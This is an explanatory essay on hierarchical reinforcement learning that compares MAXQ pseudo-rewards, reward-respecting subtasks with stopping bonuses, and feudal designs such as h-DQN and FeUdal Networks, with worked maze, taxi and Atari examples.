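MAXQ-Q converges to what Dietterich calls a *recursively optimal* policy. Each subtask's policy is the best one by that subtask's own reward, meaning the task reward plus its pseudo-reward, given the policies of its children. A *hierarchically optimal* policy is one that earns as much task reward as any policy that fits the hierarchy. A recursively optimal policy can fall short of this, because what is best within each subtask may not be best for the whole task. (A hierarchically optimal policy can fall short too, if the hierarchy rules out the best behaviour altogether.)

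Dietterich's maze with two doors illustrates the difference. One subtask, Exit, ends when the robot leaves the left-hand room by either door, and the other, GotoGoal, ends when it reaches the goal in the right-hand room. The upper exit has a true value of −2 and the lower exit has a true value of −6.

A robot is three steps from the lower exit and five from the upper one. With pseudo-rewards of zero, it takes the lower exit and loses 3 + 6 = 9 points over the whole journey. With the true exit values as pseudo-rewards, it takes the upper exit and loses 5 + 2 = 7.

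Both policies are recursively optimal, each for its own pseudo-rewards, but only the second is hierarchically optimal. Ties are also a problem. When the pseudo-rewards are zero, a robot four steps from each door has no reason within Exit to prefer either one, although it loses four more points over the whole journey if it takes the lower door. MAXQ breaks such ties by a fixed ordering of the actions, which may or may not lead to the better door for the parent task.

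The parent's values must exclude even perfectly accurate pseudo-rewards. Root's completion function already includes the two moves after the upper door, so the journey's value at Root is −5 − 2 = −7. If the program also passed the pseudo-reward of −2 up to Root, it would count those two moves twice and the value would be −9. Adding the instrumental value of a pickup to the reward for the delivery it leads to causes the same double counting.

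A bad pseudo-reward can reduce the reward earned on the task by any amount. Suppose the robot loses 1,000 points for crossing the square in front of the upper door, and a programmer has mistakenly given the lower exit a pseudo-reward of −10,000. Exit will send the robot through the upper door and lose over 1,000 points, when the lower route would lose 9. The outer values leave out the pseudo-reward and so show this loss accurately, but that protects the task only if the parent has a better option to call. Root has no other way to get the robot out of the room, so it calls Exit anyway.

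### Finding the right exit values

If the programmer can guess the true value of every exit, the recursively optimal policy will also be hierarchically optimal, as long as all the single actions are available within the subtask. But guessing these values is hard. The true value of an exit is the expected reward from there to the end of the task, so guessing it correctly requires knowing part of the solution in advance.

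Dean and Lin (1995), in *Decomposition Techniques for Planning in Stochastic Domains*, offer a way to improve the guesses. They divide a large planning problem into regions, solve each one separately and combine the solutions. One of their algorithms starts with rough values for each region's exits and uses them to solve all the regions. It then recalculates the exit values from the combined solution and solves the regions again, repeating until the policy stops changing. Dietterich reports that they proved the method converges to a hierarchically optimal policy.

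In the two-door maze, one revision is enough. With initial guesses of zero, the robot takes the lower door. Solving the right-hand room then gives exit values of −2 and −6, whichever door the robot used. With those values, Exit sends the robot to the upper door. More rounds may be needed when routes can lead back into earlier rooms, because each room's exit values then depend on the policies in the others.

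But the program has to solve all the subtasks again after each revision, and Dietterich notes that this isn't always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy. Ron Parr's 1998 approach instead prepares several policies for each subtask, each for a different set of exit values, so that at least one will be close to what the task needs. This approach can come as close to hierarchical optimality as desired, but it requires a long series of demanding calculations.

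A programmer with only a few possibilities in mind can more simply write several copies of a subtask, each with a different pseudo-reward, and let the parent choose between them. In the maze, one copy of Exit could have a large penalty for the lower door and the other for the upper door. For the robot in our example, Root's value would be −3 − 6 = −9 for the copy that leaves by the lower door and −5 − 2 = −7 for the copy that leaves by the upper door, so Root would call the second.

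Neither copy has accurate pseudo-rewards, and each would head for its own door no matter how much task reward that lost. The robot still takes the best route, because Root chooses between the copies using the task reward. A subtask can therefore focus narrowly on its own subgoal without harming the task, provided the parent has a good range of subtasks to choose from.

### Two subtasks that succeed for ever

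Mistakes in defining when a subtask ends can be worse than mistakes in the size of a pseudo-reward. Dietterich describes a bug that occurs when the robot in the two-door maze can also move west, back towards the first room. The first subtask ends when the robot leaves the left-hand room. The bug comes from defining the second subtask in a similar way, which seems natural, so that it ends successfully when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the right-hand room.

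The robot enters through the upper door, two moves from the goal. Moving one square west, back out of the room, would end the subtask sooner than reaching the goal, so the robot returns to the left-hand room. Root then calls Exit, which brings it back through the door. Unless it starts from one of a few squares near the goal, the robot goes back and forth forever.

Each subtask succeeds every time by its own standard, while the robot loses a point on every move and never reaches the goal. Root's estimates would keep falling as the losses added up, but it has only these two subtasks to call, and calling them in turn produces the loop. The fix is to count only reaching the goal as success in the right-hand room, so that leaving by a door incurs the penalty.

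A larger maze of hallways and intersections needed similar care. One subtask was to leave the current hallway by entering an intersection. The definition had to require a different intersection from the one the robot had just come from. Otherwise the learner would always learn to take one step back, because that was by far the easiest way to finish the subtask. Dietterich observes that this problem does not arise in Parr's method for the same maze, where learning within a subtask takes the whole task into account. Stepping back does not bring the robot nearer to the final goal, so a learner that counts the rewards after the subtask gains nothing by doing it.

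### Why keep the subtasks separate?

Despite these bugs, Dietterich lets a subtask learn without regard to what comes afterwards because this makes the subtask *context-free*, meaning that its solution doesn't depend on which parent called it or why. Driving to a given square is the same problem whether the taxi is empty or carrying a passenger, so Get and Put can share a single Navigate subtask. Anything the taxi learns about the streets while fetching passengers will also help it deliver them.

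A context-free subtask can also ignore facts that make no difference to it. The taxi problem has 500 states because the program must track the taxi's square, the passenger's location and the passenger's destination. Navigate needs only the taxi's square and the target. This cuts the number of values in its completion function from 8,000 to 400.

Similar savings elsewhere in the hierarchy reduce its total from 14,000 values to 632. An ordinary learner without a hierarchy needs 3,000. MAXQ therefore needs more than four times as much memory as the ordinary learner if its subtasks keep track of everything, and about a fifth as much if they ignore what is irrelevant.

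The savings also affect the speed of learning. Dietterich tested MAXQ-Q on a ten-by-ten maze in which the starting point and destination changed on each attempt. The subtasks were to reach landmarks on the way. MAXQ-Q learned about three times as fast as an ordinary learner when the subtasks ignored irrelevant facts, but much more slowly than the ordinary learner when they did not. The ordinary learner eventually found better routes, about one move shorter on average than those of the best version of MAXQ-Q. This suggests that working through landmarks made routes slightly longer in this small maze, and badly chosen subtasks could make them much longer in another task.

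The two-door maze shows why a subtask can't easily have both advantages. If the goal is sometimes at the top of the right-hand room and sometimes at the bottom, the true exit values depend on its position. An Exit subtask with accurate pseudo-rewards would need a separate set of values for each position. With pseudo-rewards of zero, Exit doesn't depend on the goal's position, so the program can reuse the subtask in every version of the maze, but the robot will sometimes leave by the wrong door.

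*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) makes the same comparison for a navigation problem, where a hierarchically optimal policy would choose the exit that minimises the total travelling time to the destination. It considers both kinds of optimality useful and notes that a MAXQ programmer can choose between them for each subtask. Making the destination a parameter of Exit would let that subtask choose its door accordingly, while the other subtasks still ignored the destination.

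### Is a MAXQ subtask a goal?

A MAXQ subtask has its own standard of success, which its inner completion function measures. The pseudo-reward only sometimes creates that standard. A bonus for the pickup doesn't change how Get ranks routes. In the storeroom, however, the task reward counted within the subtask favours leaving at once, and only the penalty makes the parcel the aim.

When the subgoal conflicts with the task, the outcome depends on what else the parent can call. The storeroom subtask will give up to 100 points of task reward to avoid a penalty of 100, and a parent with no alternative would call it and lose that reward, like Root in the room with the 1,000-point square. The whole agent then behaves just as if it valued the subgoal, even though the program never counts the subgoal in the value of the task.

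An experiment with a harder version of the taxi task, which Dietterich calls the fickle taxi task, tested something close to the case of the passenger who cancels. The passenger changes destination 30 per cent of the time, just after the taxi has carried them one square. The taxi also veers to the side on one move in five.

A taxi that follows the hierarchy strictly is slow to respond to the new destination, because once Put has called Navigate with the old destination, Navigate continues until the taxi arrives there. MAXQ-Q reached the best performance that this hierarchy allows after about 40,000 actions, and an ordinary learner took roughly twice as long to reach the same level. But the ordinary learner eventually did better, because it had no subtask to finish before it could turn round.

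Dietterich then let the program interrupt its subtasks. After every action, it starts again from Root and works out which subtask, and which action within it, now has the best value. If the passenger changes destination, the program can stop driving to the old one at the next step. MAXQ-Q also reached the best possible performance this way. The program has to introduce the interruptions gradually during training, because Root learns what a subtask leads to only when the subtask runs to its end.

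Both versions of the program had the same subtasks, pseudo-rewards and learning rule. The version that followed the hierarchy strictly kept driving to a square that no longer mattered, while the version that could interrupt a subtask stopped. We could not have predicted from the pseudo-reward alone whether the taxi would pursue a subgoal that had become pointless, because that depended on how the program used its values.

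MAXQ does have one kind of interruption built in. After each action, the program checks the ending conditions of all the subtasks under way, and if a parent task has ended, it stops the child. A cancelled pickup would therefore stop the drive immediately if the programmer had made cancellation an ending condition for Get. But the programmer would have to foresee the cancellation, whereas the program that starts again from Root can respond to any change that affects its values.

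If someone cut the reward for a delivery from 20 points to zero, C(Root, s, Get) in the example would gradually fall from 12 to −8 as the taxi made more trips. Root would then stop calling Get if it had the option of ending the shift. Nothing inside Get would change, because its values never included any of the delivery reward. If Root called Get again later, Get would fetch the passenger as efficiently as before.

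Deleting a pseudo-reward at the end of training would have no immediate effect either. The program doesn't look up the pseudo-reward when it acts, since the inner completion function already includes it. The storeroom robot would keep fetching parcels after the programmer deleted the −100, until further learning gradually removed the penalty from the stored values.

The programmer mostly controls the subgoal, but Dean and Lin's method of revising exit values would change this. If the goal in the two-door maze moved to the bottom of the right-hand room, the next revision would raise the lower exit's value and reduce the upper exit's, and Exit would start sending the robot to the lower door.

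Dietterich suggests building a similar revision into MAXQ-Q. Whenever a subtask ended, the program would move the pseudo-reward for the resulting state towards the parent's current estimate of that state's value. If the subtask ignored some facts about the state, the pseudo-reward would settle at an average over the states that differed only in those facts. Exit would still have its own standard of success, but that standard would be a forecast of the task reward and would change as the forecast changed.

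## Subtasks that keep the task reward and add a bonus for stopping

Dietterich's suggested revision would move a pseudo-reward towards the parent task's estimate of what comes next. A related approach, which goes back to a short passage in the original paper on options by Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), starts from that estimate and deliberately departs from it. They find it natural to think of an option as achieving a subgoal, so that an option for opening a door can get better at opening doors. The designer gives a *subgoal value* to each state in which the option may end. The option's value is the expected task reward while it runs, plus the subgoal value of the state where it ends, both discounted. For an option that leads to a particular hallway, that hallway could have a subgoal value of 1 and every other state outside the room a value of 0.

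In their test of this idea, all the task rewards were zero, so the subgoal never conflicted with the task. The test therefore did not show how large a subgoal value should be when the agent could lose task reward on the way to the subgoal. Sutton and colleagues address that problem in their 2022 paper on reward-respecting subtasks.

### One formula for many subtasks

An ordinary value function predicts the total task reward from a state onwards. A *general value function* can predict the total of any quantity up to any stopping point, and it adds a further value that depends on the state at that point:

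v(s) = expected value of [ c₁ + γc₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹c_K + γᴷ⁻¹z(S_K) ]

Here c is the quantity to add up, K is the step on which the behaviour stops, and z(S_K) is the *stopping value* of the state it stops in. To define a subtask, the designer fixes c and z. The learner then looks for the policy and the stopping rule that together make v as high as possible, and these two make up an option. Shortest-path and reward-respecting subtasks differ only in their choice of c and z:

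| Task | Quantity to add up | Stopping value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task | task reward | none, because the agent may not stop early |
| Shortest path to a subgoal | −1 per step | 0 at the subgoal, −∞ elsewhere |
| Reward-respecting subtask | task reward | based on the state's estimated value, but not equal to it |

A MAXQ subtask also fits this scheme, with the task reward as the quantity to add up and the pseudo-reward as the stopping value. But a MAXQ programmer decides in advance where the subtask ends, whereas in Sutton and colleagues' design the learner stops the option wherever the stopping value is at least as high as the estimated value of continuing.

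### The stopping bonus

The agent describes each state by a list of numbers called features, and estimates the state's value as a weighted sum of them:

V(s) ≈ w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

The x's are the features and the w's are weights that the agent learns. A subtask for attaining feature i uses the same sum for its stopping value, but replaces the weight wᵢ with a higher *bonus weight* w̄ᵢ, which is one of the largest values that wᵢ takes over time. The difference this makes is the *stopping bonus*:

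stopping bonus = (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ) × xᵢ(s)

Suppose a repair robot's state has two features, its battery charge (from 0 to 1) and whether it is carrying a spare part (0 or 1), with weights of 4 and 1. When the robot has half a charge and is carrying the part, the state's estimated value is 2 + 1 = 3. If the bonus weight for the part is 6, the stopping value is 2 + 6 = 8, and the stopping bonus is 5. With the same charge but no part, both values are 2, so there is no bonus.

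If a machine breaks down and the weight on the part rises from 1 to 5, the state's estimated value rises to 7. Its stopping value is still 8, so the bonus shrinks to 1. If the weight on the battery changed instead, the stopping value would change too. The subtask therefore uses the current weight of every feature except its own.

Once the agent has learned an option, it learns a model that predicts how much task reward the option will collect and where it will stop. To plan, the agent rates each option by the predicted task reward plus the estimated value of the state where the option stops. Neither term includes the stopping bonus. Like MAXQ's inner completion function, the bonus affects how the subtask behaves, but the agent decides whether to use the subtask based on task reward alone.

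### Two rooms and four bonus weights

Sutton and colleagues illustrate their design with a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway, with a patch of penalties between the start and the hallway. Reaching the goal in the far room earns 1 point, each move that ends in the penalty region loses 1, and all other moves earn nothing. The best route goes around the penalty region and takes 18 moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return is 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843.

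The agent learned its options and their models while wandering at random, and then used the models to plan. Planning with the reward-respecting option for reaching the hallway was much faster than planning with single moves alone, while planning with the shortest-path option was slower. The more likely reason for the slowdown is that a route through the penalty region is rarely part of a good plan. Having five possibilities to consider in each state instead of four might also have slowed the planner, but the reward-respecting option had the same disadvantage. The planner eventually found the best policy in all three cases.

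Sutton and colleagues then varied the bonus weight for the hallway:

| Bonus weight | Learned route | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | avoids the penalty region; in the far room, heads more for the goal than for the hallway | fastest at first, but falls behind later |
| 1 | avoids the penalty region | much faster than with the shortest-path option |
| 10 | between avoiding the region and taking the shortest path | keeps the advantage over the shortest-path option |
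| 100 | takes the shortest path, through the penalty region | as slow as with the shortest-path option |

A large bonus sends the agent through the penalties because discounting reduces the bonus by about 1 per cent for each extra move before the hallway. With a bonus of 1, an extra move loses about a hundredth of a point, far less than the one-point penalty. With a bonus of 100, it loses about one point, so saving a move is worth nearly as much as avoiding a penalty.

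The route around the region takes 12 moves to reach the hallway. Suppose a shortcut takes only eight, three of which end in the penalty region. With a bonus weight of 1, the longer route scores about 0.9 and the shortcut about −2.0. With a weight of 10, the scores are about 9.0 and 6.4. With a weight of 100, they are about 89.5 and 90.3, so the shortcut scores higher even though it still loses almost three points of task reward.

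A similar conflict arises in the far room. With a weight of 1, stopping in the hallway and reaching the goal are worth the same, so the best option heads for whichever is nearer. With a weight of 10, an agent one move from the goal would score higher on the subtask by turning round and walking back to the hallway, for about 9.6 points instead of 1. Calling the option there would not help the planner, because the option's model predicts no task reward and a finish farther from the goal.

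The hallway's true value explains some of these results. The hallway is six moves from the goal, so with the best behaviour it is worth 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. A bonus weight of 1 is close to this value, while a weight of 100 is about a hundred times too high. A weight of 0.1 is far too low, but it still exceeded the agent's own estimates, which were zero everywhere when it learned the options. The oversized penalties in MAXQ distorted behaviour in much the same way. But planning was still fast with a weight of 10, so the bonus does not have to match the true value very closely.

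### Four rooms

In a larger grid of four rooms, Sutton and colleagues made the moves unreliable. A move went in the intended direction two-thirds of the time and in each of the other three directions one-ninth of the time. The grid again had a penalty region, and the rewards and discount factor were unchanged. They defined four reward-respecting subtasks, each for reaching a different hallway, with a bonus weight of 1.

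The study compared these with three other kinds of options. Shortest-path options led to the same four hallways. *Eigenoptions* follow the main directions in the layout of the environment and ignore the task reward. The option-critic method trains its options on the task reward without subtasks.

Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by the shortest-path options, the eigenoptions and the option-critic options. Planning with single moves was slower at first than planning with eigenoptions, but it ended slightly ahead of every other method. That final lead may mean nothing, because the study measured progress by the planner's own estimate of the starting state's value, and some of these estimates rose above the highest possible value.

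The reward-respecting options mostly took the shortest path to a hallway or to the goal, but sometimes detoured around the penalty region. Much of their advantage over the shortest-path options presumably came from those detours, and the advantage might be small in an environment with nothing to avoid.

### Later systems with and without the task reward

Later research also suggests that the benefit depends on how rewards vary along the way. In *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025) compared eigenoptions based on the number of moves between states with eigenoptions based on the reward the agent collects between them. In grids where the agent lost 1 point on most moves and 20 on some squares, the agent with reward-aware options avoided those squares and earned more while exploring. Tse and colleagues also proved that if every move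 loses the same amount, both descriptions of the environment have the same eigenvectors, so taking account of the reward doesn't change the options.

Machado, who also worked on the 2022 paper, later helped build Wayfarer, an agent whose options ignore the task reward. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) explains that Wayfarer instead trains its options to move between loosely connected parts of a game. A separate network, trained on the task reward, chooses between these options and single actions. On ten especially hard Atari games, Wayfarer achieved the best results of any agent trained on a single stream of experience. Its largest gains came in games that need long exploration, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*.

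Lintunen and Machado argue that where rewards are sparse, methods that base their options on reward lack the information to form them. A stopping bonus gives an option a goal even when every task reward on the way is zero, but choosing the bonus may still depend on having found a reward. The bonus weight is supposed to be one of the highest values that the feature's weight has reached, and an agent that has never found a reward may have weights of zero for every feature. In the two-room grid, the researchers set the bonus weight themselves.

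The two results are compatible because the grid experiments tested planning with a model, while Wayfarer learns to play without one. In their survey, Klissarov and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet thoroughly examined the trade-offs between ways of combining the two kinds of reward.

Recent work also supports aiming subtasks at features, which is a separate choice from keeping the task reward. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, point out that an option aimed at a complete state is useful only in a narrow region, so an agent needs more and more such options. Their method picks a few relevant features for each subgoal. It explored quickly in three image-based environments with sparse rewards, including *Montezuma's Revenge*.

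### Why an accurate stopping value adds nothing

Sutton and colleagues warn against setting the stopping values equal to the agent's estimates of the states' values. The subtask would then approximate the main task, and solving it would "probably add nothing new".

The reason is their stopping rule. If the estimates are exactly right, a state's value already includes the most the agent could earn from there, so continuing the option can never be worth more than stopping. The option therefore stops at the first opportunity, after a single move. That move might be excellent, but the planner could already consider single moves without options.

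Accurate forecasts did not have this effect in MAXQ's two-door maze, where the exits were worth −2 and −6. The programmer had already decided that the subtask ended at the doors, so leaving the room remained a separate subtask however accurate the pseudo-rewards were. When the learner can stop anywhere, as it can here, the bonus has to distinguish the subgoal from other states.

The option-critic results offer some evidence for the warning. Option-critic gives its options no separate stopping values, and it rarely produced four distinct, useful options. Some of the options looked random in most of the grid. However, option-critic learns mainly about the states that its options visit, and Sutton and colleagues blame its slow planning partly on poor estimates elsewhere. The missing stopping values may therefore explain only part of its poor performance.

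A useful subtask has to differ from the task's current value estimates, but not necessarily from the true values. In the two-room grid, the agent estimated the hallway's value at 0, but the bonus weight of 1 was close to the true value of about 0.95, which the agent would learn later.

### A goal, or preparation?

Sutton and colleagues explain the bonus as preparation for changes in a feature's weight. If the weight never changed, the agent could learn it once, and planning would never need to revise it. A subtask for attaining the feature is useful when the weight varies, because the agent can learn the option before the weight becomes high.

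For example, suppose driving to the airport is usually worth little to a taxi program but is worth a lot when several flights land together. With a bonus weight taken from the busy times, the program can learn on a quiet day how to reach the airport while losing as little reward as possible on the way. When the flights land, the weight on being at the airport rises to the bonus weight and the stopping bonus falls to zero, so the airport has the same value in the subtask as in the task. The subtask therefore differs from the task only when the program has little reason to carry it out.

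The program can learn the option without deliberately driving to the airport. In the two-room experiment, the agent learned from random moves alone how to reach the hallway. Learning how to attain a subgoal is therefore separate from pursuing it, and a subtask can have its own standard of success before the agent acts on it.

This makes the subtask look like a device, but only if the feature is sometimes worth as much as the bonus weight implies. The hallway is never worth more than about 0.95, so an agent with a bonus weight of 100 is preparing for a situation that cannot arise. Its option ranks routes in an order that the task reward would never produce, which on Abel and Ho's account is a different goal, even though the formula for the bonus is the same as with a realistic weight.

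By the agent's own estimates, an option will also never give up more task reward than the largest stopping bonus it could get. With a weight of 1, it would not give up three points to reach the hallway sooner, but with a weight of 100 it might.

If the feature lost all its value, perhaps because the airport closed for the day, the stopping value would stay the same and the option would still lead there, so the planner would have to respond. When Sutton and colleagues measured the returns their agent earned, it chose again between single moves and options after every step. Such an agent can drop an option halfway, as soon as its estimates favour something else. The whole agent therefore treats the airport as a means, even though the option by itself treats it as an end.

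In these experiments the researchers chose the hallways and the bonus weights. Sutton has since proposed OaK ("options and knowledge"), an architecture in which the agent would make such choices itself. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the agent would continually construct new features, set itself a subtask for a feature, learn an option for the subtask and a model of the option, and plan with the model. The blogger galtay, in notes on a 2025 talk by Sutton, adds that the agent would rank its features, pose subtasks only for the highly ranked ones, and record how useful everything turned out to be. Such an agent could presumably drop a subtask that no longer helped, which neither a MAXQ program nor the two-room agent can do.

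Sutton calls such subtasks goals. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes a lecture in which Sutton showed a video of a baby trying out one toy after another, and compared its play to learning soccer or a foreign language. "We set some goals," Sutton said. "We set problems for ourselves." A child practising with a ball is pursuing a goal in the ordinary sense, even if the skill becomes useful only years later, so an activity can be both preparation and the pursuit of a goal.

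Sutton also said that there were no large-scale examples of OaK yet, mainly because neural networks still cannot reliably learn continually. It is therefore not yet known whether an agent that sets its own bonus weights would keep them close to what its features are worth.

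## Feudal learning and h-DQN: modules rewarded only for their subgoal

MAXQ subtasks and reward-respecting subtasks both count the task reward that the agent collects on the way to a subgoal. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Dayan and Hinton described an older design that leaves this reward out. It is a hierarchy of learning modules, modelled on a feudal estate, in which every module below the top gets its rewards from the module directly above it. Each manager sets tasks for its sub-managers and rewards or punishes them, and only the lowest modules act in the world.

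A command starts out as an arbitrary label. The sub-manager learns by trial and error which behaviour earns a reward when it receives that label. For Dayan and Hinton, the label's meaning to the sub-manager is just how it influences the sub-manager's choices.

### Reward hiding and information hiding

Dayan and Hinton call their main rule *reward hiding*. A manager must reward a sub-manager for carrying out an order, whether or not this helps with the manager's own task. Suppose a manager has to find a passenger and orders its sub-manager to drive to the station, but the passenger is outside the hotel. The sub-manager still gets its reward for driving to the station, and it gets none if it goes to the hotel instead, even though that would achieve the manager's goal.

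Rewarding a sub-manager only for reaching its subgoal lets it learn from bad orders. If it is told to drive to the wrong place, it still learns how to drive there. The lower modules can become quite competent before the program has completed the whole task once, which helps when the task reward is too rare to learn from.

MAXQ keeps a subtask's pseudo-reward out of the parent's values. Reward hiding in feudal learning also keeps the parent's reward out of the subtask's values, so the sub-manager receives no information about whether its work is useful.

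The other rule, *information hiding*, limits each module's access to information about the others. A sub-manager receives its own orders but not its manager's. A super-manager has no access to how its manager carried out an order. Managers also represent the world only as finely as their own choices require, so a module that chooses between districts needs no information about streets. But a manager needs a signal when an order has succeeded and a rough measure of the effort it took.

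### Managers in a maze

Dayan and Hinton tested the design on a maze with a hidden goal. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on down to single squares, with a manager for each region. A manager could order a move to the next region north, south, east or west, or a search for the goal within the current region.

A manager updated its estimate of an order's value only if the agent had moved as ordered at every lower level. Otherwise, a manager that had ordered a move south might credit that order with the results of a move east. In the passenger example, a sub-manager that strayed to the hotel would get no reward, and its manager would learn nothing about the order to go to the station.

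In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal program was slower at first than an ordinary learner without a hierarchy. It wasted many moves on impossible orders and on searching the wrong regions. Later it learned much faster, because a single high-level order could send it to explore a distant part of the maze. In other mazes, it overtook the ordinary learner sooner as the task became more complex. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune the learning settings, and they advise care in interpreting the results.

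They then moved the goal, as experimenters move the water in a rat's maze. The rat adjusts almost at once, but the program's upper levels behaved more habitually, and it was slow to stop searching the old place. The lower modules could still get around the maze, though, and once the program stopped searching there, it explored efficiently. It had even learned to move between regions in ways that were no use for reaching the first goal.

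The hierarchy also had drawbacks. At one square the program went north when south would have been better, because of how the maze was divided into regions. Sub-managers also had to learn to carry out every order they might receive, including useless ones. A sub-manager with access to its super-manager's task could sometimes do better by ignoring its manager's order, but if every module had that information, each would face a problem as large as the whole maze.

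Dayan and Hinton compare the result to a rat whose mind is "a hierarchy of little Skinners", after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals with rewards. In this picture, every module has an aim that another module trained into it.

### Two value functions and a critic

The h-DQN agent that Kulkarni and colleagues built has two levels of this kind, both of them deep neural networks. Its upper module, which chooses the goals, is called the *meta-controller*, and its lower module is called the *controller*. A third component, the *internal critic*, checks whether the agent has reached the goal and rewards the controller if it has. Training repeats the following steps:

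1. The meta-controller picks a goal g, usually the one with the highest estimated value but sometimes a random one.
2. The controller picks an action, given the current state and g. The environment returns a new state and a task reward.
3. The critic gives the controller its own reward r, which depends only on whether the agent has reached g.
4. The program stores the state, goal, action, r and new state in the controller's memory, and adds the task reward to a running total F.
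5. Both networks learn from random samples of their own memories.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the agent reaches g or the game ends. The program then stores the starting state, g, F and the final state in the meta-controller's memory. If the game is still going, the meta-controller picks a new goal.

Each network shifts its estimates towards a target. If s′ is the next state for the controller, and the state where the controller stopped for the meta-controller, the targets are

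controller: r + γ × (highest value of any action in s′, given the same goal)

meta-controller: F + γ × (highest value of any goal in s′)

The two modules therefore learn from different information:

| | Controller | Meta-controller |
|---|---|---|
| Input | state and current goal | state |
| Output | one action | one goal |
| Reward | from the critic, for reaching the goal | all task reward collected during the attempt |
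| Missing from its memory | task reward | individual actions and the critic's reward |

h-DQN uses reward hiding but little information hiding, because both modules receive the full image of the game. The controller can learn to avoid a skull that kills the player, but only because dying ends the attempt before the critic gives a reward. The meta-controller's target discounts the future once per goal, however many actions the goal took, so slow and fast routes have the same value in that target unless they earn different amounts of task reward.

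### A chain of six states

Kulkarni and colleagues first tested the scheme, without neural networks, on a row of six states. The agent starts in the second state, and the first state is the exit. Moving left always works, but moving right works only half the time and otherwise takes the agent left. Reaching the exit earns 1 point if the agent has already visited the sixth state and 0.01 if it has not.

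The best plan is to keep trying to move right until the agent reaches the far end. Each attempt is then a fair coin toss, and the agent starts one step from the exit with five steps between the two ends, so it reaches the far end first with probability 1/5. The expected task reward is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208

An agent that chooses actions at random moves right only a quarter of the time and reaches the far end in about one attempt in 121. Ordinary Q-learning, the comparison method, settled on going straight to the exit for a reward of 0.01. The hierarchical agent learned to choose the fourth, fifth or sixth state as its goal, and averaged a reward of about 0.13.

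Exploration probably explains part of the gap between 0.13 and 0.208, because both modules still made a tenth of their choices at random at the end of training. Random moves by the controller alone would lower the best possible average to about 0.17.

When the goal is the sixth state, at the far end, the critic rewards the controller for reaching it, though the task gives no reward until the agent reaches the exit several moves later. The critic rewards the controller for reaching any goal, including the exit. If the meta-controller chose the exit at the start, the controller would go straight there and get its full reward, while the agent would earn only 0.01 from the task. Only the meta-controller learns which goals are worth choosing, and the controller's values contain no information about this.

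### *Montezuma's Revenge*

The larger test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must climb down ladders and pass a skull to reach a key worth 100 points. Opening a door with the key earns 300 more. A standard deep learner scored 0, and the best earlier system in the comparison averaged 4.16.

Kulkarni and colleagues wrote a custom object detector to supply the possible goals, such as ladders, doors and the key. They then trained the controller for about 2.3 million steps on goals picked at random, without regard to the score. Dayan and Hinton had this kind of practice in mind. After about two million more steps with both modules learning, the agent regularly took the key and opened a door, scoring about 400 points.

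The agent learned to reach the goals and to choose between them, but people had decided what could be a goal. In *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Rafati and Noelle (2018) kept the same two modules but had the program find its own subgoals by looking for clusters and unusual events in its recent experience. They tried this on the game's first screen and on a set of rooms containing a key and a car.

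The agent in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) got further into the game, visiting several other rooms and scoring up to 2,600 points. It learned its own subgoals, and two of them, a ladder and the key, matched places that Kulkarni and colleagues had chosen by hand. But without the hand-built goals it needed far more experience, taking somewhat under 200 million steps to solve the first room.

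Progress on the game has not depended on feudal designs. Vezhnevets and colleagues credit a significant advance to a non-hierarchical agent that got extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar states. Wayfarer, the 2026 agent whose options ignore the task reward, made some of its largest gains on this game. h-DQN's score of 400 points is now mainly of historical interest.

### Letting the worker have some task reward

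FeUdal Networks give up strict reward hiding. The upper module, called the Manager, sets a direction in a learned space of states. The lower module, the Worker, gets a subgoal reward for moving in that direction, averaged over the previous ten steps. It learns to maximise

task reward + α × subgoal reward

where α sets the weight of the subgoal reward. The Manager learns from the task reward alone.

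Vezhnevets and colleagues also trained a purely feudal Worker, with no task reward. It did worse than the Worker with both rewards, but better than the other variants in the same comparison. One of those had no subgoal reward and trained the Manager's output only through its effect on the Worker's actions. Both rewards therefore seem to have helped, although the variant without a subgoal reward also differed in how its Manager was trained. The best weight on the subgoal reward, α, varied by game. Agents with higher α tended to score better in *Gravitar* and *Amidar*, while lower values worked better in other games.

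A strictly feudal controller misses task reward that lies off the shortest route to its subgoal. Suppose the key is ten steps away by the direct route, and a twelve-step route passes a gem worth 50 points. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 from the critic, the direct route is worth about 0.91 to the controller and the longer one about 0.90. The controller therefore takes the direct route, however many points the gem is worth. A worker that also received task reward could take the detour, as could a MAXQ subtask.

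*Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, by Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues (2017), tested several mixtures of subgoal reward and task reward. Every hundred steps, the upper module chose a patch of the screen or a feature in the agent's visual network, and the lower module got a reward for making it change. With subgoal rewards alone, the agent did very badly, because it could only do what its short list of subgoals allowed. With no subgoal reward, it did about as well as an ordinary agent. The best mixture in all four games gave three-quarters of the weight to the task reward.

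Screenshots from *Montezuma's Revenge* show how such a mixture can affect a conflict between the modules. The upper module chose the patch around a ladder, and the lower module moved the player there. The upper module then chose a different patch, but the lower module moved the player toward the key instead. This is a single episode, but a strictly feudal controller would have received no reward for pursuing the key over the chosen patch.

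*When to Re-Plan* (2026) applies the feudal idea inside a model that reasons by changing its hidden state, the numbers a network passes from one step to the next. A manager sets a direction, and a training loss compares it with the direction in which the worker's hidden state moved. Such a subgoal need not correspond to any event in the outside world.

### What does the separate reward contribute?

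In a November 2017 update to their paper, Dilokthanakul and colleagues reported that an agent without a hierarchy did as well as their hierarchical agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* when trained on the same mixture of rewards. They concluded that the upper module's decisions had not contributed significantly to the hierarchical agent's success. The extra reward may have helped mainly by teaching the network useful visual features.

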